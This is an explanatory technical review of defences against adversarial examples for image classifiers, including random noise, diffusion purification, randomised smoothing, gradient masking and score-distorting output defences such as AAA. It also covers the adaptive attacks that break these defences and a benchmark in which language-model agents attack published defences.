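If four random draws give slopes of 2, −1, 3 and 0 for one pixel, the attacker uses their average, 1, to decide how to change the pixel. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 20 draws cut it by a factor of about 4.5. An attacker without access to the gradient can do something similar by submitting the same image repeatedly and averaging the scores.

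Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the simplest random preprocessor, which adds Gaussian noise of size ν to each query. An attacker who tries a step of size μ in direction u wants to know f(x + μu) − f(x), where f stands for the margin. The service reveals

f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are separate random draws. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's step, the difference mostly reflects the noise. For random search, Qin and colleagues prove that the probability of a reversed comparison is at most

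2 L ν √d / |f(x + μu) − f(x)|,

where L limits how fast the margin can change and d is the number of values in the image. This is an upper limit on how often noise can mislead an attacker, so it cannot guarantee any protection. The case for the defence has to come from experiments.

Chen and colleagues, who designed a competing output defence, tested the noise against Square Attack with perturbation limits of ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

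| Model | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after 100 queries | Accuracy after 2,500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 94.78% | 39.38% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 91.05% | 60.83% | 49.15% |
| ImageNet | No | 77.11% | 52.27% | 9.25% |
| ImageNet | Yes | 75.32% | 58.67% | 50.54% |

The input noise protected about half of the CIFAR-10 images from an attack that otherwise succeeded on nearly all of them. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.73 percentage points, because it pushed some of them across the decision boundary. A label-preserving output defence avoids this loss because it never changes the predicted label.

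The 49.15% probably overstates how well the noise protects the model, because the standard Square Attack does not average repeated queries. Qin and colleagues gave their attacker 10,000 queries and a larger limit of ε = 0.05. Square Attack failed on 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images with one query per candidate, 16.2% with five and 12.1% with ten, even though the repeated queries came out of the same budget. On ImageNet, averaging slightly raised the failure rate of NES, an attack that estimates gradients, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because repetition left fewer queries for making progress.

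Even unlimited averaging would give the attacker only the average margin over noisy copies of the image, not the exact undefended margin. Qin and colleagues use this to derive a limit on how much averaging can help, which becomes tighter as the noise grows relative to the attacker's step.

Attackers can also take larger steps. When the step and the noise were both 0.01, NES almost never failed on a CIFAR-10 model. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) had reported that slight noise, added with one line of code, neutralises most query-based attacks, but Qin and colleagues argue that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise by ignoring larger steps. Larger steps do, however, make the gradient estimate less accurate.

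A defender with access to the model can add more noise by first training the classifier to tolerate it. On a CIFAR-10 model, this raised Square Attack's failure rate from 11.6% to 37.8% when attackers tuned their step size and averaging. Clean accuracy fell from 93.60% with the smaller noise to 92.40% with the larger noise.

Input noise also affects label-only attackers in a way that no label-preserving output defence can. Near the decision boundary, noise can make the model label the same image "cat" on one query and "fox" on the next. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which small amounts of input noise impeded every existing label-only attack.

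### Purification

Noise can drown out an adversarial change, but it leaves the classifier with a noisy picture. Purification tries to repair the picture as well. It uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to redraw the input before classification. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, treats DiffPure as the standard example. DiffPure adds noise in small steps,

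x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z,

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and β_t sets how much of it enters at step t. The defence stops while the main shapes are still visible. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears with it.

White-box attackers found the purifier hard to attack. It redraws even clean images, so an attacker using BPDA cannot treat it as the identity function. Attackers also need EOT to handle its randomness. The exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and storing dozens of steps exhausts a GPU's memory. Early tests therefore used approximate gradients, and *ADBM* (2024) judged those tests insufficient.

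Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the intermediate images and the noise. To compute the gradient, they recompute one step at a time, starting from the last, and multiply the results by the chain rule. This takes about twice as long, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. They tested the method on 510 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255.

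| How the attacker obtained the gradient through DiffPure | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| BPDA, pretending the purifier does nothing | 86.08% |
| Approximation used in DiffPure's own tests | 70.64% (as originally reported) |
| DiffAttack, an earlier specialised attack | 61.57% |
| Exact gradient | 42.75% |

The defence is the same in every row, so most of its apparent strength came from weak attacks. On 100 ImageNet images with ε = 4/255, an attack using exact gradients left one classifier with 22% accuracy, compared with 40.93% in DiffPure's own tests. On CIFAR-10, a purifier based on a different kind of generative model had a reported accuracy of 54.90%, but exact gradients reduced a slightly modified version to 6.08%.

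The purifier also needs suitable training data. Du and colleagues used a simpler diffusion purifier to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier kept 35.48% accuracy when the purifier was trained on CIFAR-10, but only 7.65% when the purifier was trained on a dataset called FOOD.

Researchers disagree about how to score a defence that gives a different answer each time. Du and colleagues classify 50 purified copies of each adversarial image and combine the results, because counting an attack as successful after one unlucky draw can overstate its strength. When they rescored *DiffAttack* (2023) this way, the defence's accuracy under attack rose from the originally reported 46.88% to 61.57%. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) criticise tests that purify each image only once, because a real attacker can resubmit it. If an image fools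 the defence 10% of the time, ten attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success.

Both objections are reasonable, and the right score depends on the service. A service that combines 50 purifications can claim roughly Du and colleagues' figure, but it needs 50 times the computation. One that purifies each query once should count resubmissions, and *DiffBreak* concludes that diffusion purification "collapses" under that rule. *Keep It Real* (2025) gives a sense of the gap, estimating one diffusion purifier's worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. That estimate comes from only 64 images, though the attack still took two days on two high-end graphics processors.

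Kassis and colleagues also explain that a purifier gives the attacker a new target, because the diffusion model is itself a neural network with gradients. They argue that an attack through the whole pipeline makes the diffusion model redraw the image so that the classifier gets it wrong.

*NADD* (2026) proposes another purifier and tests it with attacks that average over 20 draws. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies purification to web pages that AI agents read, and its attack uses exact gradients through every denoising step. The attack evidently missed some weaknesses at its original length, because when it ran for 180 iterations, one of the two purifiers checked lost another 2.5 percentage points and the other lost 15, though this test covered only 20 pages.

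Diffusion purification therefore still gives some protection against attackers who have the model, but much less than its first tests suggested. All these tests used white-box attacks, so they don't show how well it works against someone who can only send queries.

### Randomised smoothing

A defence that survives the known attacks may still fall to the next one. Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the label that wins the vote, so it combines preprocessing with a change to the output. If each copy is x + σz, with z Gaussian noise, the defended label is

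h(x) = the class k for which f most often returns k on x + σz.

Suppose "cat" wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the classifier cannot label them very differently. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the share of votes for "cat" falls only to

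Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority whenever

‖δ‖₂ < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this guarantee in 2019. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. No attacker can change the label within that distance, whether they have the parameters, the scores or only the labels. In practice the service estimates p from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

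The guarantee also covers only small changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an attacker who moves each one by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74, more than five times the certified distance. Qin and colleagues add that the vote multiplies the computation needed for every query, that the heavy noise lowers clean accuracy, and that averaging may help an attacker estimate gradients.

Rewriting the scores cannot produce such a certificate. A label-preserving s leaves the set A unchanged, so if an adversarial example exists within some distance, no valid certificate can cover that distance. (If f already has a certificate, the defended model keeps it without improving it.) An s that may change labels does not solve the problem either, because it receives only one list of scores and must treat an altered cat and a genuine fox alike if they produce the same list. Smoothing has more information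 because it runs the classifier at many points around the image.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that each attacker knows which defence the service uses.

| | Label-preserving output defence | Rounding or compression | Random input noise | Diffusion purification | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attacker | Reads the logits before s changes them | Approximates the gradient (BPDA) | Averages the gradient (EOT) | Uses exact gradients and EOT, with partial success | Cannot succeed within the certified distance |
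| Score-based attacker | Sees misleading scores | Can identify and model t | Recovers some accuracy by averaging | Not covered by the tests above | Same certificate |
| Label-only attacker | Sees the same labels as without the defence | Identifies t, then attacks efficiently | Sees labels vary near the boundary | Not covered by the tests above | Same certificate |
| Transfer attacker | Finished examples still work | Some examples may fail | Some examples may fail | Some examples may fail | Same certificate |
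| Clean labels | Unchanged | Some change | Some change | Some change | Some change |
| Decision boundary | Unchanged | Moves | Varies between queries | Moves and varies between queries | Moves |
| Cost per query | Small | Small for JPEG and rounding | Small | Dozens of extra network runs or more | One classifier run per noisy copy |
| Access to the model | Scores only | None | None, though retraining helps | None, but needs a suitable generative model | Labels only, though retraining with noise helps |

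## Why do output defences fail against an attacker who has the model?

Anyone who has the parameters of the classifier f can run it without the output defence s, often by returning the logits one line earlier in the code. They can then run PGD using the gradient of the logits. The adversarial examples they find also fool the defended service, because a label-preserving s removes none of them, as proved in the previous section. The defence therefore does not change accuracy under the best possible white-box attack.

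If s sometimes changes the top class, as the reverse sigmoid can, the attacker runs each finished example through s and discards any that no longer work. Chen and colleagues concede that post-processing does not improve worst-case robustness, meaning accuracy against the strongest attack within the limit.

The defence can still hinder a white-box attacker who leaves s in place. By the chain rule, the gradient through the whole pipeline is

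∇_x ℓ(s(f(x)), y) = J_f(x)ᵀ · J_s(f(x))ᵀ · ∇_s ℓ.

J_f describes how each logit changes with each pixel, and J_s describes how each returned score changes with each logit. The defender can make J_s zero or reverse its sign, but this does not change J_f. Standard attack software differentiates whatever model it receives, so a tester who gives it the whole pipeline may see the attack fail and report the failure as robustness.

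All this assumes that the attacker has the parameters of f. Someone who knows only the formula for s still has to send queries and read s(f(x)). They can sometimes undo s, for example by taking logarithms of exact probabilities and dividing by a known constant. But rounding may remove the information they need, and two different original scores can produce the same output from the reverse sigmoid. Publishing the design of an output defence therefore reveals much less than publishing the network. An attacker can still get the parameters, though, when a company builds its service on a downloadable model without retraining it, or ships the network inside a phone app.

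### A margin of 200

A very simple wrapper can stop a standard white-box attack. Suppose a network with two classes gives cat a logit 2 higher than fox, so that softmax returns 88.1% and 11.9%. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, give the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit k as

∂ℓ/∂z_k = P_k − o_k,

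where P_k is the probability of class k, and o_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The derivatives here are −0.119 for cat and +0.119 for fox, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss should lower the cat logit and raise the fox logit.

If we multiply both logits by 100, the label is still "cat", but the margin is 200 and the probability of fox is about e^(−200), or 1.4 × 10^(−87). The smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can store is about 1.4 × 10^(−45), so the computer records the probability of fox as 0 and that of cat as exactly 1. Both derivatives are then zero, and they remain zero when the chain rule multiplies them by 100. PGD therefore doesn't change the image, even if an adversarial example is one step away.

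The attacker can get a direction back in several ways. The table gives the derivatives with respect to the original logits.

| What the attacker computes | Cat logit | Fox logit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on "cat", no wrapper (to be raised) | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| Loss on "cat", wrapper, single precision (to be raised) | 0 | 0 |
| Loss on "cat", wrapper, double precision (to be raised) | 0 | 1.4 × 10^(−85) |
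| Loss on "fox", wrapper, single precision (to be lowered) | 100 | −100 |
| Margin of cat over fox, wrapper, single precision (to be lowered) | 100 | −100 |

Double precision recovers only the fox logit's share of the gradient, but PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient can guide it. Targeting "fox" works because the network assigns that class a probability of 0 when the attacker wants 1, the largest possible error. The margin works because it is computed without softmax. An attacker who has the parameters could also divide the logits by 100 before softmax.

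### Gradient masking

The wrapper is a case of gradient masking. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists non-differentiable operations, randomness and numerical instability as ways to mask gradients. Rounding the input is a non-differentiable operation, and the multiplied logits are numerically unstable.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The attacks used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for steps without a usable gradient and expectation over transformation (EOT) for random steps. The paper made masking a standard concern for testers, who have since had to show that a defence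 withstands an attack designed for it, because masking can make a standard attack fail.

### Defensive distillation

An early and influential defence worked much like the ×100 wrapper, though its designers did not present it that way. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, train a first network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T:

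p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).

The defender then trains a second network at the same T, using the first network's probabilities as labels. After training, the defender sets T back to 1. The second network has learnt logits large enough to give confident answers after division by T, so without the division they are far too large for softmax. With T = 100, removing the division multiplies the inputs to softmax by 100.

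Papernot and colleagues reported that their defence cut attack success on one network from 95% to below 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the gradient.

Tuna and colleagues later compared an ordinary network for handwritten digits with a distilled one. At ε = 0.2, the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, succeeded on 98.19% of images against the ordinary network and 2.71% against the distilled one. The targeted version's success rate fell only from 90.05% to 77.77%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the margin between logits, succeeded on 99.96% of images even after distillation. Tuna and colleagues credit Katzir and colleagues with the explanation that confidence in the true class removes the untargeted gradient but leaves the targeted one at full size, as in the table above.

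### A loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a loss that is unaffected by the size of the logits. They call it the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)).

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin, and the attacker tries to raise the whole expression above zero. The cat image from the first section had logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, which give −1.5/3.0 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −150/300, also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the value either. The formula needs at least three classes.

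DLR is part of AutoAttack, a package that runs four attacks in turn and has become a common first test for new defences. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other DLR. The third also uses gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack, which Croce and Hein included partly to detect gradient masking.

That safeguard is much weaker for an output defence. If the tester runs AutoAttack on the whole pipeline, Square Attack uses the altered scores and the other three attacks differentiate through s, so one wrapper could misdirect all four. To test white-box robustness, the tester has to run AutoAttack on f alone.

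### Error-correcting output codes

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report these figures in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Without new techniques, they broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had withstood their designers' adaptive attacks. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

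One of the thirteen changes how a network represents its answer. In a usual classifier, the target for "cat" is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the targets for any two classes differ in only two positions. In 2019, Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a codeword of, say, 32 values, each +1 or −1, chosen so that any two codewords differ in 16 positions. The network produces 32 outputs z, and an S-shaped function σ such as tanh squeezes each one to between −1 and 1. The probability of class k with codeword C_k is then

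p_k = max(σ(z) · C_k, 0) / Σ_i max(σ(z) · C_i, 0).

If the outputs match the codeword for cat exactly, cat scores 32 and fox scores 0. Reversing one output where the two codewords differ lowers cat's score by 2 and raises fox's by 2, so the attacker must reverse eight of these outputs to make the scores equal. Verma and Swami also split the outputs among several separate networks to make it harder to change many at once. With ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, they reported 57.4% accuracy under PGD, against 47.0% for a well-known network trained on adversarial examples.

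They argued that the defence did not rely on gradient masking, because accuracy on handwritten digits fell quickly as ε grew. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph, which still showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that ε, an attacker can turn every pixel of every image the same mid-grey. The classifier must then give every image the same label, which is right for about one digit in ten. Accuracy of 40% therefore meant that PGD was missing adversarial examples that an attacker could construct by hand.

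The cause was in the code, which computed the loss by applying the S-shaped function, a logarithm, softmax and then another logarithm. This sequence is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the S-shaped function and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, tried five random starting points for each, and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any step of the search. This reduced accuracy to under 5%.

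These changes altered the function that the attacker differentiated, because the sum of the raw outputs may not rank the classes in the same order as the squeezed outputs. This doesn't matter as long as the final images fool the original defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the full defence, or something close to it, with the simplest loss that increases only when the attack gets stronger.

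Rescaling the logits isn't always enough. Another of the thirteen defences trained a network to place each image near a fixed point for its class, and used the negative distances to those points as logits. The highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the gap was the same as in the ×100 example. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped softmax and moved each image towards the point for a wrong class, which reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

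They claim only that the original tests could not support the reported accuracy, not that the ideas behind these defences are worthless. Every group of designers accepted that the attacks worked, except one that did not reply.

### Squeezing the logits

Tuna and colleagues tried to repair the weakness of defensive distillation against targeted attacks. They add a sigmoid or tanh to each logit just before softmax. As in distillation, they divide its input by a high temperature during training and drop the division afterwards. With tanh, the gradient for class k contains the product

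(P_k − o_k) · (1 − ẑ_k²) · ∂z_k/∂x, where ẑ_k = tanh(z_k).

Training pushes ẑ_k towards 1 for the true class and −1 for the others, so the middle factor is close to zero for every class. A targeted attack makes the first factor large, but the product is still close to zero.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks use ε = 3/255, and the last two use a comparable limit on the Euclidean length of the change.

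| Attack | Ordinary network | Distilled | With sigmoid | With tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
| Same, targeted | 57.36% | 57.22% | 0.46% | 0.22% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 2.93% | 1.36% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 2.22% | 0.87% |

The protection cost some clean accuracy, which was 83.95% for the ordinary network, 82.37% with sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh.

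Tuna and colleagues let the attacker know every parameter, but their results depend on the attacker using the model "as it is". A real attacker can remove the tanh. Because tanh always rises with its input, the class with the highest z also has the highest tanh(z), so removing the tanh leaves the label unchanged. The attacker can then differentiate z directly, and the gradient no longer includes the vanishing factor from tanh. The same holds for the sigmoid.

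Changing the loss while keeping the tanh would not be enough. If three saturated outputs are 1, −1 and −1, the DLR loss is −2/2 = −1, and it stays at −1 when the image changes slightly. DLR cancels a constant multiplier but cannot restore differences that tanh has flattened.

Tuna and colleagues did not test an attack on z. They also left out Square Attack, although they mention that it can break defences based on gradient masking. The network learnt its parameters with the tanh in place, so with the tanh removed it may differ somewhat in robustness from an ordinary network. The published success rates don't measure this difference, because every attack tested had to work through the tanh. Tuna and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients but, unlike Athalye and colleagues, they treat this as protection against someone who has the parameters.

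### Confidence that looks like robustness

Masking can also arise by accident. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that text classifiers whose confidence was far too high or too low appeared more robust than they were. Some were miscalibrated by design, others as a side effect of training.

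Attacks on text usually replace words, using the classifier's probabilities to decide which replacements help. An extremely confident model may return 1.000 for every candidate sentence, so the attacker can't tell useful replacements from useless ones. Raina and colleagues found that much of this apparent robustness disappeared when attackers rescaled the logits with a suitable temperature. They recommend that testers do the same before comparing models.

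Their result matters for output defences because temperature changes only a model's confidence, not its labels. Two models can therefore give identical labels on every input and still get different robustness scores from the same attack. A training method that makes a network overconfident may also make it seem robust, but dividing the logits by a constant would remove that apparent robustness.

### Signs of gradient masking

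Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several results that should make a tester suspicious, and the defences above supply examples of most of them.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One large step beats many small ones | Repeated steps can correct earlier mistakes, so they should do better | Sigmoid network at ε = 3/255: 4.07% success with one step, 2.61% with twenty |
| A larger limit barely helps | Every image within the old limit is also within the new one | Distilled network: 15.01% at ε = 3/255, 15.11% at 6/255 |
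| An attack without gradients beats one with them | The parameters should be an advantage | Square Attack beat PGD on the digit network in the first section |
| A very large limit leaves many images correct | The attacker could erase the image | Error-correcting codes: nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
| Rescaling the logits changes the result | It changes no labels | The network with logits near −200: accuracy fell from 24% to 18% |

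Another sign on their list is that random changes within the limit find adversarial examples when the gradient attack does not.

A weak attack can produce similar symptoms without any masking. Tramèr and colleagues retested a group of networks trained to disagree with one another, whose reported accuracy was 48% after ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, and raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack, and then adding a different kind of attack, brought it to 0%. The gradients were usable, but the original attack had stopped too early.

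Testers also use the signs of gradient masking to argue that it is absent. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, found that transfer attacks had almost no effect while white-box attacks had severe effects. Masking usually produces the opposite pattern, so this result is evidence against it. However, the study did not run the full AutoAttack package, and a defence can mask some gradients without showing every sign.

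One can test a label-preserving output defence more directly by running the same white-box attack on the undefended model f and the defended model s(f(x)). Since both have the same adversarial examples, any extra accuracy in the second run comes from the defence misleading the attack.

### Breaking defences automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own analysis. Language models that write and run code have since begun to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions from a teaching course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if its attack cuts accuracy to less than half its value on clean images.

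The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), gives the later results:

| Attacker | Teaching versions broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In the earlier version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published implementations to run as a function from images to scores, and made 22 of those differentiable. It managed a useful single gradient step on 13 and broke 11 with a full iterative attack. When masked gradients pointed the wrong way, it never found the fix. Much of the difficulty had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

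A broken entry in the benchmark does not prove that the original defence fails, since the researchers may have used a simplified version or poor settings. Unbroken entries may still be vulnerable. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and the project's public archive of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models would probably break more than 37%. A pure output defence should also be among the easier targets, because the agent only has to find the line of code that computes the logits and attack from there.

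## Can distorted scores mislead an attacker who can only query the model?

An attacker without the parameters cannot run the model without its output defence, so they see only the scores the defender chooses to return. In 2022, Chen and colleagues used this advantage to build a defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA). It worked very well against ordinary score-based attacks, but in 2026 two research groups showed that attackers can undo much of its effect by changing direction whenever their search stalls.

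### Why aim at the scores?

Researchers usually judge a defence by its worst-case robustness. The standard way to improve this robustness is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. It takes several times as much computing power as ordinary training and makes the network less accurate on ordinary images. The adversarially trained networks that Chen and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 87.02% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 66.30% on ImageNet, compared with 94.78% and 77.11% for ordinarily trained networks.

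Chen and colleagues argue that worst-case robustness is the wrong target for a deployed service. Its attackers see only scores, so the defender can make the scores useless for finding adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that AAA does not help against white-box, transfer or label-only attacks. They consider transfer attacks impractical and label-only attacks too slow to matter. They also warn that AAA would raise a model's AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner", which is the gradient masking described in the previous section. Adversarial training is less accurate on clean images but gives some protection against all of these attacks.

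### A margin that runs backwards

AAA divides the range of possible margins into bands of equal width and reverses the margin within each band, so that within that band the margin seems to grow as the attacker approaches the decision boundary. Reversing the margin across the whole range would make the model's most confident answers look like its least confident ones.

Let m be the true margin between the two highest logits, and τ the width of a band. Chen and colleagues call the centre of each band an attractor:

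a = (⌊m/τ⌋ + ½) · τ.

The brackets mean rounding down. Without the ½, the first attractor would lie at zero, on the decision boundary, and the defence might change the label.

The linear version of AAA aims to report the margin

m* = a − α(m − a),

where α controls how steeply the reported margin runs backwards. Chen and colleagues use τ = 6 and α = 1. True margins between 0 and 6 then have an attractor of 3, and the formula becomes m* = 6 − m. As the true margin falls from 5 to 1, the reported margin rises from 1 to 5.

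The sine version adds a wave to the true margin:

m* = m − ατ · sin(π(1 − 2(m − a)/τ)).

With τ = 6 and α = 0.7, the two versions give these values in the lowest band:

| True margin | Reported, linear | Reported, sine |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Suppose a random-search attacker faces the linear version with an image whose true margin is 5, reported as 1. The attacker discards a change that lowers the true margin to 4.5, because the reported margin rises to 1.5, and keeps one that raises the true margin to 5.5, because the reported margin falls to 0.5. The true margin therefore climbs towards 6 and stops there, because just above 6 the reported margin jumps to about 12.

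The attacker can still succeed with a large enough step, such as one that takes the true margin from 5 to below zero and so changes the label. Wider bands make such steps rarer but distort the scores more.

The linear version has jumps between bands. If the true margin falls from 6.1 to 5.9, the reported margin drops from 11.9 to 0.1, which might reveal the defence to an observant attacker. The sine version joins the bands smoothly. It makes the reported margin move opposite to the true margin only in the middle of each band, between true margins of about 4.3 and 1.7 in the table.

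### From a target margin to a list of scores

The formulas give only a margin, but the service has to return a score for every class. AAA starts from the original logits and adjusts them to minimise

|margin(z) − m*| + β · |confidence(z) − p*|.

Here z is the list of returned logits, and confidence(z) is the highest probability that softmax computes from it. The defender gets the target confidence p* by dividing the original logits by a temperature, chosen on a separate set of images to correct the model's overconfidence. The weight β, set to 5, balances misleading attackers against giving users an accurate confidence.

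No formula solves this problem directly, so AAA runs 100 small optimisation steps for each image. These steps add little computation because they change only the logits and never rerun the network. On a CIFAR-10 network, the time per image rose from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds.

The two targets can conflict. If the true margin is 5, the model may be 99% confident in "cat", but the linear version's target margin is 1. At that margin, the probability of "fox" must be at least e^(−1), or 37%, of the probability of "cat". The reported confidence in "cat" therefore cannot exceed 73.1%, so the optimisation has to trade one target off against the other.

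The optimisation also doesn't require the original class to keep the highest score, although in practice the class nearly always does. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 94.78% to 94.84%, and Javeri and colleagues later measured accuracy losses of at most 0.3 percentage points on other networks.

### Tests with ordinary attacks

Chen and colleagues ran their main CIFAR-10 tests on all 10,000 test images with ε = 8/255. The table shows accuracy under attack after 2,500 queries. SimBA uses random search, while Bandits, like NES, estimates gradients.

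| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Input noise | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.78% | 87.02% | 91.05% | 94.84% |
| Square Attack | 0.09% | 67.44% | 49.15% | 80.59% |
| SignHunter | 0.04% | 66.79% | 47.82% | 76.71% |
| SimBA | 3.95% | 75.85% | 64.34% | 83.36% |
| NES | 12.24% | 81.01% | 68.19% | 85.95% |
| Bandits | 41.03% | 76.25% | 41.65% | 78.36% |

AAA performed best against every attack tested, without lowering clean accuracy. On an ImageNet network with ε = 4/255, it kept 62.51% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 51.11% for adversarial training.

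Square Attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.36% in its first 100 queries, but the next 2,400 lowered it by less than a percentage point. This fits the formula, because a search that doesn't escape early is likely to stay trapped.

AAA also protected accuracy better than adversarial training against larger changes to the image. When Chen and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change to 2.5, the network with AAA kept 63.46% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network kept 25.19%. Combining the two defences gave 73.72%, though with the lower clean accuracy of adversarial training. With the combination, an attacker who learns to work around the distorted scores also still faces a network that is harder to fool.

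QueryNet, a hybrid attack that trains three substitute models on the target's outputs to guide its search, did much better than Square Attack without using any knowledge of the defence. It reduced accuracy to 49.63% on the network with AAA and to 0.03% on the undefended network.

### The attacker turns around

An attacker who knows about the linear version can reverse the acceptance rule:

keep the new image if its reported margin is higher; otherwise discard it.

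If the true margin starts at 5, the attacker now keeps a change that lowers it to 4.5, because the reported margin rises from 1 to 1.5. Further changes lower the true margin to 1, reported as 5, and then to 0.1, reported as 5.9. The next useful change takes the true margin below zero and changes the label, so this attacker can use the distorted scores as an accurate guide to the decision boundary.

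Chen and colleagues tested this "opposite" attack and a "bidirectional" one that searches both ways. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.38% | 81.36% | 78.34% |
| Bidirectional | 57.09% | 62.91% | 76.69% |
| Opposite | 94.78% | 57.31% | 76.41% |

The opposite attack cut accuracy with the linear version by 24 percentage points, but it still left more images correctly classified than the ordinary attack did on an undefended network. The bands may explain part of the difference. Suppose an image starts with a true margin of 8, which the linear version reports as 10. An attacker who maximises the reported margin reaches a true margin of 6.1, reported as 11.9. The next step down would drop the reported margin to near zero, so the attacker rejects it. The opposite attack therefore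 reaches the decision boundary only for images that start in the lowest band, unless the attacker makes a lucky jump.

The sine version lost only about two points to either adaptive attack, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it could mislead adaptive attackers too. But their adaptive tests stopped at 100 queries, so a search that used some of them moving in the wrong direction had few left to recover.

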